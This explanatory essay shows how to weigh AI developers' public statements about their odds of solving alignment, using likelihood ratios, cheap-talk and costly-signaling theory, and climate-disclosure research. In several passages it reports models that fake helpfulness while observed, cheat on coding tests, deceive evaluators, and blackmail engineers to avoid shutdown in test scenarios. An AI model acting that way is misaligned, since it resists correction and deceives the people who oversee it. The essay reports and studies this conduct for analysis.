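# How to discount what organizations say about their odds of solving AI alignment

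## What organizations say about their odds, and what a reader can learn from it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The companies that build the most advanced systems and smaller research groups both work on this problem, and people at both sometimes say publicly how likely they think they are to solve it. Legislators, investors and job applicants treat those remarks as evidence about how dangerous AI development is. The remarks are hard to weigh because the speakers hold most of the evidence and often gain if others believe them.

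Alignment is hardest for systems more capable than their makers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy essay from the developer of the Claude models, explains why with a comparison from chess. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People overseeing a superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would be in the novice's position. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, described the same problem in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. He said the job was to tell a system that truly wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are looking. The two look exactly alike under observation. A customer who finds today's chatbots helpful has therefore learned little about whether a developer's methods will work on later systems.

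Developers have some ways of telling the two apart, such as looking inside a model, altering it, erasing its memory and running many tests on it. Outsiders mostly cannot do these things, and Anthropic argued in its essay that serious safety research on large models requires building them in-house. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that outsiders are "often ill-equipped to assess" whether a developer's actions match its stated principles. They contrasted this with aviation, where passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions rather than on a manufacturer's publicity. They wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood other people can judge from evidence and argument.

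Outsiders still lack much of that evidence. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, worried that Anthropic had loosened a security requirement in its own safety policy because the protections it had ready for a new model, Claude Opus 4, did not meet the old requirement. If so, the company may have been in breach before the change. He concluded that outsiders "have to trust Anthropic quite a bit" to rule this out. Even government testers can be in this position. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had not shared its latest model with security bodies outside the United States. These included Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested a new OpenAI model before release only a week earlier.

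### The forms that stated odds take

People who cannot inspect the evidence rely on what the developer tells them. Here, "stated odds" means any public expression of how likely an organization is to solve alignment. Few of these expressions are percentages.

On returning to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, Paul Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that it had a "~10% chance" of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its labor obsolete. A footnote defines those goals as finding explanations for the behavior of trained models automatically and efficiently, doing so for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to predict behavior that nobody could discover just by running the model many times.

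This statement is careful, but it could easily be misquoted as the probability that somebody solves alignment, and so could two other figures in the post. One is Christiano's guess of a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he presented ARC's approach as a backup for that case. The other is an estimate that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

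Speakers more often use words than numbers. In the 2023 interview Leike said of OpenAI's new alignment program, "I think it's pretty likely going to work." Some listeners will take that to mean 60% and others 90%. OpenAI had also set the program a goal of solving the problem within four years. Leike called the deadline ambitious but said the team still thought it could meet it. A deadline implies some odds of success, but readers can infer little about anyone's confidence from the date alone, because some managers set only targets they are sure of meeting, while others set targets they half expect to miss in order to motivate their teams.

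Anthropic's *Core views* describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient for alignment. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, and preventing it is feasible but takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

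The company also described its own role in each case. If alignment is easy, its alignment work mainly speeds up useful applications, and it might turn to helping policymakers with AI's effects on society. If alignment is moderately hard, it tries to find safe training methods and spread them. If alignment is unsolvable, it collects evidence that safety techniques do not work and tries to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can prevent dangerous systems from being developed. Because signs of this last case may be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic said developers should assume they may be in it until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

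Anthropic attached no probability to any of its three scenarios, although a footnote to the same essay puts the likelihood of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. Without probabilities, a range of scenarios cannot turn out wrong. The essay does make one useful claim, which is that "the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic scenarios" until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic applied this to its own research. If its methods produced models that passed even very hard tests, it might be in a very good scenario or one of the worst, so by its own reasoning good test results are weaker evidence than they look. It thought that only interpretability, the effort to work out what computations a network performs, offered much hope of telling which scenario it was in.

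Anthropic's essay didn't say how likely the company thought each scenario was, so a reader asked in an online discussion. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, declined to give an "official organizational probability distribution" but wrote that staff views averaged out to something like a uniform prior over the possibilities, with little evidence so far to move it. Some colleagues were very pessimistic and others optimistic. A uniform prior over three scenarios would give the pessimistic one a probability of about a third, which Olah called "absolutely terrifying." Olah's reply gave readers more information about the odds than the essay had. Another participant pointed out that the odds matter because scaling up models quickly is fine in the optimistic scenario and very risky in the pessimistic one.

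The range of difficulty that at least one insider considers plausible has not narrowed much. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed pretty well aligned. But Hubinger's view remained close to the one labeled "Anthropic" on a chart by Olah, which compares levels of difficulty to things like the steam engine and the Apollo program. Hubinger thought little evidence had arrived to rule out the Apollo level. The misbehavior seen so far was the kind people could still detect.

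Much of what circulates as an organization's estimate is one employee's or director's, and Olah's answer shows how far colleagues can differ. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano, who had by then joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, thought the risk of a takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. The headline identifies Christiano by the board seat, but Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen and not giving the board's views.

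### Whether the speaker believes it, and whether the belief is right

Readers tend to confuse whether the speaker believes each of these statements with whether the belief is likely to be right. The first question is about sincerity, or how well the statement matches the speaker's private belief (the probability the speaker would give if nothing depended on the answer). The second is about accuracy, or how well that private belief matches the world.

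Evidence about whether an organization's statements match its beliefs may have no bearing on whether those beliefs are correct. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a post quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon charged that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If that is true, their public statements are more hopeful than their beliefs, but their fear may still be unfounded. Outsiders have to take the charge on trust, as they do the executives' own words, because it is one person's account of private conversations. Coxon had also just accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

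The opposite mistake is to adopt a researcher's figure because the researcher seems honest. Leike's optimism in 2023 rested partly on the argument that, for many tasks, including alignment research, checking work is easier than producing it, so people could hand much of the research to AI and check the results. A listener can believe Leike was sincere and still doubt that the argument holds for research too complicated for any human to follow.

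Access to internal results does not remove that doubt. Leike, who had by then moved to Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Insiders know far more than outsiders about present systems, but they too have to extrapolate to later ones, so even sincere estimates can change a lot. The same article reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Either the evidence had changed a great deal, or one of the two figures was a poor reading of it.

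### Why statements lean one way

The most familiar reason to doubt companies' sincerity is that their leaders want to hype their work and raise funds, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts of when AI will match humans, notes. The review still advises against dismissing these leaders entirely, because they see the next generation of systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. When they talk about alignment, the motive to hype remains, but their early access and track record count for less. A company may know what its next model can do, but nobody has yet seen an alignment method succeed or fail on a superintelligence.

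Hiring creates a similar incentive to sound hopeful. OpenAI's announcement of its four-year goal included an appeal for researchers and engineers, and Christiano's 10% appears in a post that advertises for a chief of staff and an automation lead. Few people would leave a good job for a project whose director thought it hopeless. Leaders also have to keep up the morale of current staff, who may be spending years on research with no certain result. And a developer that gave itself poor odds would give legislators an argument for restricting it. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, already argues that safe AI is possible but that companies will not achieve it without regulation.

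Some incentives push towards alarm instead. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which may appeal to investors. Research groups funded to reduce a danger do better when donors think the danger is large, and a company may welcome strict rules if its rivals would find them harder to meet. Weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Many people took this for either a blunder or "fear marketing," according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios thought neither explanation fitted well, because prominent figures in the field had given similar estimates for years.

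Both pressures can affect the same document. A recruitment post like Christiano's works best if its readers believe the danger is grave enough to need the project and the odds are good enough to justify joining it. So a reader who knows only that a speaker has a stake in an estimate can't yet tell whether to adjust it up or down. This doesn't show that Christiano shaded his figure, and 10% is a modest number for a recruitment post.

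Selection can also bias estimates when nobody has an incentive to exaggerate. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, so experts' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are probably too early, perhaps by decades. The same effect applies to research agendas. Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of success, and many researchers each make an honest, careful estimate of that chance, with the estimates spread evenly between 0% and 20%. The average estimate is correct. But if only the researchers with estimates above 12% join, their average will be 16%, which is 60% higher than the true chance.

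In alignment, this sorting probably skews opinion in two directions. Many people enter the field because AI worries them, so they may be more pessimistic than average about the danger. Each then picks the agenda that looks most promising, so they may be more optimistic than average about their own work. Christiano's post fits this pattern, warning that most current methods could fail together and calling ARC's approach the most promising single backup. People also leave for opposite reasons. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he believed current strategies will be enough, while Coxon left out of fear that they will not. Those who stay are more likely to think that the problem is unsolved and that their work on it is worthwhile.

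### How far a statement should move a reader

All of this comes down to one comparison. A hopeful statement is evidence of success only to the extent that the organization would be less likely to make it if its program were going to fail. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the statement if the program will succeed, divided by the probability of the same statement if the program will fail. The reader starts with a prior, the probability held before hearing the statement, turns it into odds, and multiplies:

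odds after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives an organization's program a 30% chance of success, which is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that the organization would speak hopefully 90% of the time if the program were going to succeed and 75% of the time if it were going to fail. Hearing the organization speak hopefully should then multiply the reader's odds by 90/75, or 1.2. The new odds are about 0.51, which is a probability of about 34%.

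Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such programs, 300 will succeed and 700 will fail. Hopeful statements come from 270 of the successes and 525 of the failures, so 270 of the 795 hopeful programs, or 34%, will succeed. A confident statement from an expert with inside knowledge should therefore raise the reader's estimate by only four percentage points. If the organization would have made the statement whether its program was going to succeed or fail, the ratio is 1, and the reader should stay at 30%.

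This ratio depends on both the sincerity of leaders' statements and the accuracy of their private views. Suppose the leaders of a program that will succeed are privately hopeful 80% of the time, and the leaders of one that will fail are privately hopeful 50% of the time. Suppose also that hopeful leaders always sound hopeful, and that the others sound hopeful half the time for the sake of investors or staff. Leaders then sound hopeful 90% of the time when the program will succeed and 75% of the time when it will fail, as in the example. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much less a reader learns because leaders shade their statements, and how much less because they judge their odds poorly.

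| Assumption about the speaker | Hopeful statement if the program will succeed | Hopeful statement if it will fail | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some shading, imperfect judgment | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
| No shading, same judgment | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 41% |
| Same shading, perfect judgment | 100% | 50% | 2 | 46% |
| Hopeful whatever the prospects | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |

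The figures are invented. In the second row, the reader's estimate reaches only 41% even though the speaker is completely honest, because honest people working on a hard problem are often hopeful about programs that fail. A reader who establishes that a speaker is sincere still has to allow for that over-optimism.

With a real statement, the reader has to estimate these percentages. The first step is to write the claim down in a form that events could contradict. The reader then asks what the organization gave up or risked by making it, and whether it runs against the speaker's interest. Next, the reader compares the speaker's past statements with what happened, and the organization's words with where its resources go. Finally, the reader combines the findings into their own estimate and judges how far to rely on it.

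## Writing the claim down so that it can be checked

Readers can't judge a hopeful remark without knowing what would make it false, and memory of the wording is unreliable. A year later, a critic may remember "we think we can solve this" as a promise, while a supporter remembers it as a statement that success was possible. Recording the speaker's exact words at the time settles what was said. Brundage and colleagues warn that when outsiders cannot verify AI developers' claims, both ambiguous and false claims put people at risk.

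### What goes into the record

A record of a claim needs eight entries: the exact words, the date, the speaker (and whether they speak for the organization), the event claimed, the deadline, the conditions, the probability, and what would count as failure. If the speaker left something out, the reader should write "not stated," because filling the gap with what the speaker probably meant leads to testing a claim that nobody made.

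OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving alignment within four years is a good practice example, because Leike supplied most of the entries when Filan pressed him in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Leike said the event was working out how to align a system vastly smarter than humans with a set of human values. It did not include choosing the values, preventing misuse or governing AI well, though he thought the world needed those too. The deadline was mid-2027. After two years, the team wanted to know which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, meaning an AI system that does alignment research about as well as people do, and after three years, to have mostly finished building one.

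Leike also made the goal conditional on AI models being capable enough by then to do useful alignment research. His team had tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and found it wasn't smart enough. If later models fell short too, he told Filan, the project might take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. A reader who wrote down only the deadline would count the lack of a solution in mid-2027 as a failure, and Leike might fairly reply that the condition hadn't held. With the condition written down too, the reader would first check whether capable models existed. When Filan asked what would happen if they did exist and the team still missed its goal, Leike said the team would have to tell the public.

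A reader could use "pretty likely" as the probability, a phrase Leike gave 80,000 Hours the same year. The reader should also record that the phrase comes from a different interview and may refer to the program in general, not to the four-year deadline.

### Leike's post of January 2026

Leike's later writing is harder to record. By January 2026 he was leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and he published a post titled *Alignment is not solved*, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable." He wrote that he had grown nervous early in 2025, as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Researchers had long worried that such training might teach models to pursue goals of their own and hide them, and several models from that period cheated on coding tests or deceived people in evaluations. Leike wrote a memo to colleagues about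 this, but by his own account it came to look too pessimistic, because models released later that year behaved much better.

The vaguest claim in the post is the subtitle. It specifies no event, date or probability, and it is hard to imagine what could refute it. Even a disaster would not, since Leike points out that a solvable problem can go unsolved. He is a little more definite when he writes that the automated alignment researcher is "in sight" and that a series of small improvements to existing models will lead to it. But "in sight" sets no deadline, so decades could pass without the researcher being built and the claim would still not be refuted.

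Other claims are much easier to check. Leike writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was a lot more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and that Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. He bases this comparison on automated auditing, in which one AI system acts out a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another AI system then judges the transcript. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best available, and someone with the same auditor and judge could repeat the comparison.

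The most concrete claim is Leike's, that agentic misalignment went to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. Agentic misalignment is Anthropic's name for harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent. In one of the company's fictional scenarios, models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. If Sonnet 4.5 or any later Claude model had a high blackmail rate on the same test, Leike's claim would be false.

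The table shows how the vaguest and the most concrete claims look as records.

| Entry | The headline | The test result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Alignment "increasingly looks solvable" | Agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0" |
| Date | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Speaker | Leike, giving his own view | Leike, reporting his team's results |
| Event | Not defined; probably that people can find a way to align superintelligence | Claude models almost never misbehave in Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests |
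| Deadline | Not stated | Already true of models from Sonnet 4.5 onward |
| Conditions | People keep doing the work | The tests stay the same |
| Probability | Not stated | Presented as fact |
| What would count as failure | Not stated | A Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 that often misbehaves in those tests |

The test result is about models that existed in January 2026, while the headline is about systems that nobody had built. Leike acknowledges this gap in his post. His team can still understand what its models produce, and relies on this to write training data, study transcripts and judge progress. Once models do things that people cannot follow, he expects that many current approaches will no longer work the same way. He compares this to improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He calls it the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved.

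The post makes other concessions that belong in the record, because quoting only its title or subtitle leaves them out. Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks," which have no clear answer to check against. The team made little progress and didn't really know why. He also warns that AI research is starting to automate itself, so capabilities may improve too quickly to leave much time for aligning superintelligence.

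It also matters who is speaking. Leike writes "we" when he describes results and "I" when he says how optimistic he is, which suggests that he is giving his own verdict on Anthropic's data. The year before, his colleague Hubinger published a gloomier post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. He thanked Leike among those who discussed it or commented on it. So neither title is Anthropic's official view. Anthropic itself said on its website in 2026 that fully aligning highly intelligent models is still an unsolved problem.

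### What readers hear in the word "likely"

The probability entry causes trouble whenever a speaker uses a word instead of a number. The best evidence on how people read such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes a table defining its terms, in which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" means above 90%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the terms that way. In the study, 223 volunteers from a university community read 13 sentences containing such terms, most taken directly from an IPCC report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

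One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table at any time. Two others saw a numerical range printed next to each term, and one of these groups saw ranges narrower than the official ones. Among people who saw no numbers in the text, the median estimate for "likely" was 67%, so about half of them put it below the IPCC's range or barely inside it. The median for "very likely" was 86%, which is below the official minimum. A quarter of the subjects took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

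The table of definitions helped only slightly. Numbers in the text helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Many people still misread a term with its definition right beside it. Budescu and colleagues found no link between these differences and the reader's age, sex or general attitude to climate change.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger survey with similar results, based on almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

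Readers can misread the IPCC's "likely," but the term has an official definition. Leike had published no definition when he said "pretty likely" in 2023, so nobody can say which of his listeners understood him correctly. The record should keep his words and add a range, marked as the reader's own interpretation. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw no numbers typically thought "likely" could cover about 30 percentage points. A range of roughly 50% to 80% would therefore be reasonable for a bare "likely," and a wider one would be safer because people also interpret the word differently. If the reader's conclusion would change from one end of the range to the other, the word is too vague to support it.

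A vague probability is harder to interpret when the event is vague too. Budescu and colleagues noticed that people assigned a higher number to "likely" in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a sea level rise of four meters. Other differences between the sentences might explain this, but they advised authors to define events as precisely as possible and to use probability terms mainly for unambiguous events. "Solving alignment" is much less precise than a four-meter rise in sea level.

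### Numbers that belong to a different event

Even an exact percentage can mislead if the reader attaches it to the wrong event. If an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, the other 90% includes every future in which humanity survives, for whatever reason, so it isn't the expert's estimate that alignment will be solved. Suppose that, out of 100 possible futures, the expert expects extinction in 10 and solved alignment in 45. In the rest, governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence (20), developers keep unaligned systems under tight control (15), or AI systems take power but leave people alive (10). This expert gives alignment a 45% chance of being solved.

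A different mix would give a different answer, and a 10% chance of extinction is compatible with any chance of solving alignment from zero to 100%. Even 100% is possible, because people could use a perfectly aligned system to kill everyone. Transformer reports that the estimate of 5–8% from Dalrymple, the British programme director, holds even if alignment research makes no further progress. Subtracting that estimate from 100% would therefore be a mistake, because it would give alignment research a 92–95% chance of success even without further progress.

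Conditional estimates lead to a different mistake. When a researcher says "if we have enough time, there's an 80% chance we'll solve this," the 80% applies only to futures with enough time. The overall chance is:

P(success) = P(success if there is time) × P(there is time) + P(success if there isn't) × P(there isn't)

If the chance of having enough time is 50%, the first part of the sum is 80% × 50%, or 40%, which is all that follows from the statement. The rest depends on how often researchers would succeed in a hurry, which the speaker did not mention. The total stays at 40% if they never would, and rises to 50% if they would a fifth of the time. Someone who records 80% has assumed that the condition is certain to hold.

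The conditions attached to an estimate can matter more than anything else in it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover under plans that require different amounts of political will. The estimate is 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. If a reader gives the cooperative plan a 10% chance of happening and assumes, for simplicity, that the only alternative is almost no effort, the overall risk is 10% × 7% plus 90% × 75%, or about 68%. Reporting Greenblatt's estimate as 7% without its conditions would badly misrepresent what he expects.

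A speaker can also replace the event with an easier one. Leike does this openly in his post, stating in a heading that his team's job is not to align superintelligence directly. He argues that the team only needs to build a model that is as good as its members at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model would then work out how to align superintelligence. In 2023 he had called the automated researcher an "instrumental goal," a step towards the solution that OpenAI had given itself four years to find. A reader who recorded the claim as "solve alignment" should not mark it as achieved when somebody builds a good automated researcher.

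The easier event would make the original one more likely, but two more things would have to go right. Suppose developers have a 90% chance of building a model as good as they are at alignment research, a 70% chance that they can trust the model if they build it, and a 60% chance that a trustworthy model finds a correct solution in time. The chance of reaching superintelligence safely by this route is then 90% × 70% × 60%, or about 38%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a 90% chance of building the model is not a 90% chance of solving alignment.

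People disagree about how much those steps matter. Leike argues that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, so can a human-level automated researcher, and that his team can check its work because alignment research is their own field. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less confident. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, they argue that even automated researchers that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, because so much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise.

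A commenter under Leike's post gave a reason such errors might survive. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, they might all make the same mistake. Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times, which would catch one-off errors but do less about an error of judgment that the model makes every time. His answer is better for the areas he lists where progress is measurable, so the dispute is about how much of the remaining work falls outside them.

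### Vagueness as a warning sign

Vagueness makes the record harder to fill in, but it might also reveal something about the speaker. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) tested this on companies' climate promises in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*. They built a "cheap talk index" for annual reports. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can verify. The index approximates it as the share of a report's climate commitments that are non-specific. A company that makes 20 commitments and gives no specific details for 12 of them scores 0.6.

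People could not easily read enough reports to do this at scale, so Bingler and colleagues used ClimateBERT, a language model with extra training on more than two million paragraphs about climate. It identified the commitments in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 and separated the specific ones from the rest. The reports came from companies in the MSCI World Index, a list of about 1,500 large firms. They report that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the period, while the measure of cheap talk increased by almost 80%.

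The results on behavior are mixed. Bingler and colleagues found that companies with vaguer commitments increased their total emissions faster from 2017 to 2020, but found no such link over the whole decade. Companies with higher scores also tended to get more bad press about environmental incidents the next year, but bad press was associated with vaguer commitments too, so it is hard to tell which came first. An AI company's vague promise is therefore a reason to look more closely at what the company does, but it is far from proof that the company will do nothing.

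The same study compared ways of getting companies to be more specific. Firms that publicly backed a set of voluntary disclosure guidelines were, if anything, slightly vaguer than others. Firms that a coalition of investors had chosen for direct engagement scored about four to six percentage points lower on the index, which means they were more specific. Compulsory reporting may not help much. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026), in *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, applied the index to 50 large European firms and found that the median score rose from 0.550 to 0.592 after new European Union reporting rules took effect. They had only one year of data under the new rules and no comparison group, so something else may have caused the rise. The investors' success fits what happened in 2023, when Filan, an outsider, kept asking Leike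 what the goal meant and got milestones and a definition.

Bax and colleagues also warn that vague language can come from legal caution or standard templates, with no intention to mislead. Vagueness is even easier to excuse in alignment, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A researcher who announced a 63% chance of solving it would be claiming knowledge that doesn't exist. Brundage and colleagues themselves accept that some important claims cannot be verified.

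This is a fair objection to demanding exact numbers, but an uncertain speaker can still be clear. A range of 20% to 70% expresses a lot of doubt but still rules out very low and very high odds. Budescu and colleagues recommend giving a range whose width matches the evidence and explaining where the uncertainty comes from. Speakers can also say what would change their minds. Christiano gave ARC's most ambitious goals only a 10% chance, but he defined them in enough detail for others to recognize success.

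Leike's post comes close to doing this. He says that research taste, the judgment of which questions are worth pursuing, could be a bottleneck that is hard to automate. Even without knowing whether it will be, he could have said how little progress on fuzzy tasks, by what date, would make him less hopeful. The omission leaves readers no way to tell whether the worry has come true, but it doesn't show that he was hiding anything.

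### Precise claims about small things

A reader who distrusts vague claims may trust precise ones too much. A company could score well on the climate index by making dozens of exact commitments about its light bulbs. Similarly, a footnote in Leike's post reports an informal poll in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. That is good evidence that the assistants are useful, but not that they are aligned, because a deceptive assistant could be just as useful.

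The "essentially 0" result is more relevant, but narrower than it seems. Anthropic later explained that Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenarios like those in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic also found that training on prompts very similar to the test could greatly reduce blackmail without improving a model's results on a separate audit. The record should therefore name the exact test, especially since *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found agentic misalignment in newer Claude models with new scenarios.

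A precise claim can also have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Any company that sells AI agents has strong reasons to stop them blackmailing customers, and it can probably do so with methods that would fail on a far more capable system. Suppose Anthropic had a 95% chance of getting blackmail close to zero if its methods will work on superintelligence, and an 85% chance if they won't. The ratio is then about 1.1, and a reader who gave the methods a 30% chance of working on superintelligence should raise that to about 32%.

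## Asking what the statement cost the organization

A record of a claim shows what an organization said, but a company whose program is failing can say the same thing if it gives up nothing by doing so. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Much of their advice is to ask what the speaker gave up, and whether an insincere speaker would have given it up too.

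### How much free talk can convey

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey real information. In their model, a speaker knows something that a listener doesn't, and would like the listener to believe something a little different from the truth. The speaker can still inform the listener, but only in broad categories, which become less useful as the two sides' interests move apart.

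Suppose a company knows its chance of solving alignment, and a reader thinks every figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The reader wants an accurate estimate, but the company wants the reader's estimate to be 10 points too high, which would help with hiring without creating expectations it can't meet. The reader can't rely on an exact figure from the company. If the reader believed it, the company would add 10 points, and if the reader subtracted 10 points, the company would add 20.

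A company can communicate honestly with two vague messages. Suppose it says "poor" when its chance of solving alignment is below 30% and "good" when it is higher. A reader who understands this will estimate 15% after "poor" and 65% after "good," the middles of the two ranges. A company whose real chance is exactly 30% wants the reader to think 40%. Both estimates are 25 points away from that, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Below 30% it does better by saying "poor," and above 30% by saying "good," so it has no reason to lie.

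In this example, the dividing line is 50% minus twice the exaggeration the company wants. If it wants the reader's estimate to be 20 points too high, the line falls to 10%. The company then says "good" nine times out of ten, and hearing it raises the reader's estimate only from 50% to 55%. At 25 points the line reaches zero, and a statement can't inform the reader if the company gives up nothing by making it. The same is true of a company that always wants to sound as hopeful as possible. The model also suggests another reason why speakers use vague words such as "likely". If a speaker has a known bias, they may have no way to make an exact figure believable.

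### When a cost separates the sincere from the insincere

Another economist, Michael Spence, described in 1973 how a cost can make a message believable, using education as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can show them, even if it teaches nothing useful for the job, as long as able people can earn it at lower cost than others. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026), a study of companies' environmental claims, likewise states that a signal is informative only if low-quality firms find it too expensive to imitate.

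Suppose an AI company delays a model to show that it takes alignment seriously, and being believed would bring it new staff, investment and goodwill worth 100. The delay proves the company's sincerity only if it would cost a sincere company no more than 100 and an insincere company more than 100. The costs can differ because a company that fears its own model also benefits from the delay, while an indifferent company only loses sales.

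| Cost to a sincere company | Cost to an insincere company | Who delays | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 140 | Only the sincere company, which comes out 40 ahead | A company that delays is sincere |
| 60 | 60 | Both, and both come out 40 ahead | Nothing |
| 140 | 140 | Neither | Nothing, because sincere companies don't delay either |

People most often forget the second row. A delay that costs a billion dollars is no evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would have paid the same amount. The third row may matter more in a competitive industry. Rosenstock (2023) warned in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that expensive signals might be "incompatible with competitive success," in which case a reader can't conclude much from a company's failure to send them.

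In practice, some sincere companies would refuse the delay and some insincere ones would accept it. If 80% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would accept, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a reader who thought a company had a 50% chance of being sincere should raise that to 67% after seeing it accept.

Some evidence suggests that acts requiring substantial money or effort are a better guide than acts requiring little. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki compared how well 200 large European firms scored on climate disclosure in 2023 with how much they emitted. The gap between disclosure and performance was smaller at firms that used more renewable energy or invested more in environmental improvements. It was larger at firms in a flagship stock index, where investors press companies to look good. But using renewable energy directly lowers the emissions that the study counted as performance,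 so part of the first result follows from how performance was measured. The index effect also disappeared when the researchers used a different environmental rating.

### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist James Fearon applied these ideas to governments in 1997. He distinguished two ways a state can show that it means what it says. It can sink costs, by doing something expensive and unrecoverable, or it can tie its hands, by making a promise that it would suffer for breaking.

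Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identified two mechanisms missing from Fearon's pair. The sender can bear a signal's cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether the sender follows through, which makes four combinations. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on following through? | AI example |
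|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing to verify what AI systems do |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost by following through | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

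Most real acts combine several of these kinds of cost. Quek's example is a military base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. A company that builds a testing facility has paid for the building, but it can still stop funding the staff. Installment costs are therefore weaker evidence when a company announces them than after it has paid them for some years.

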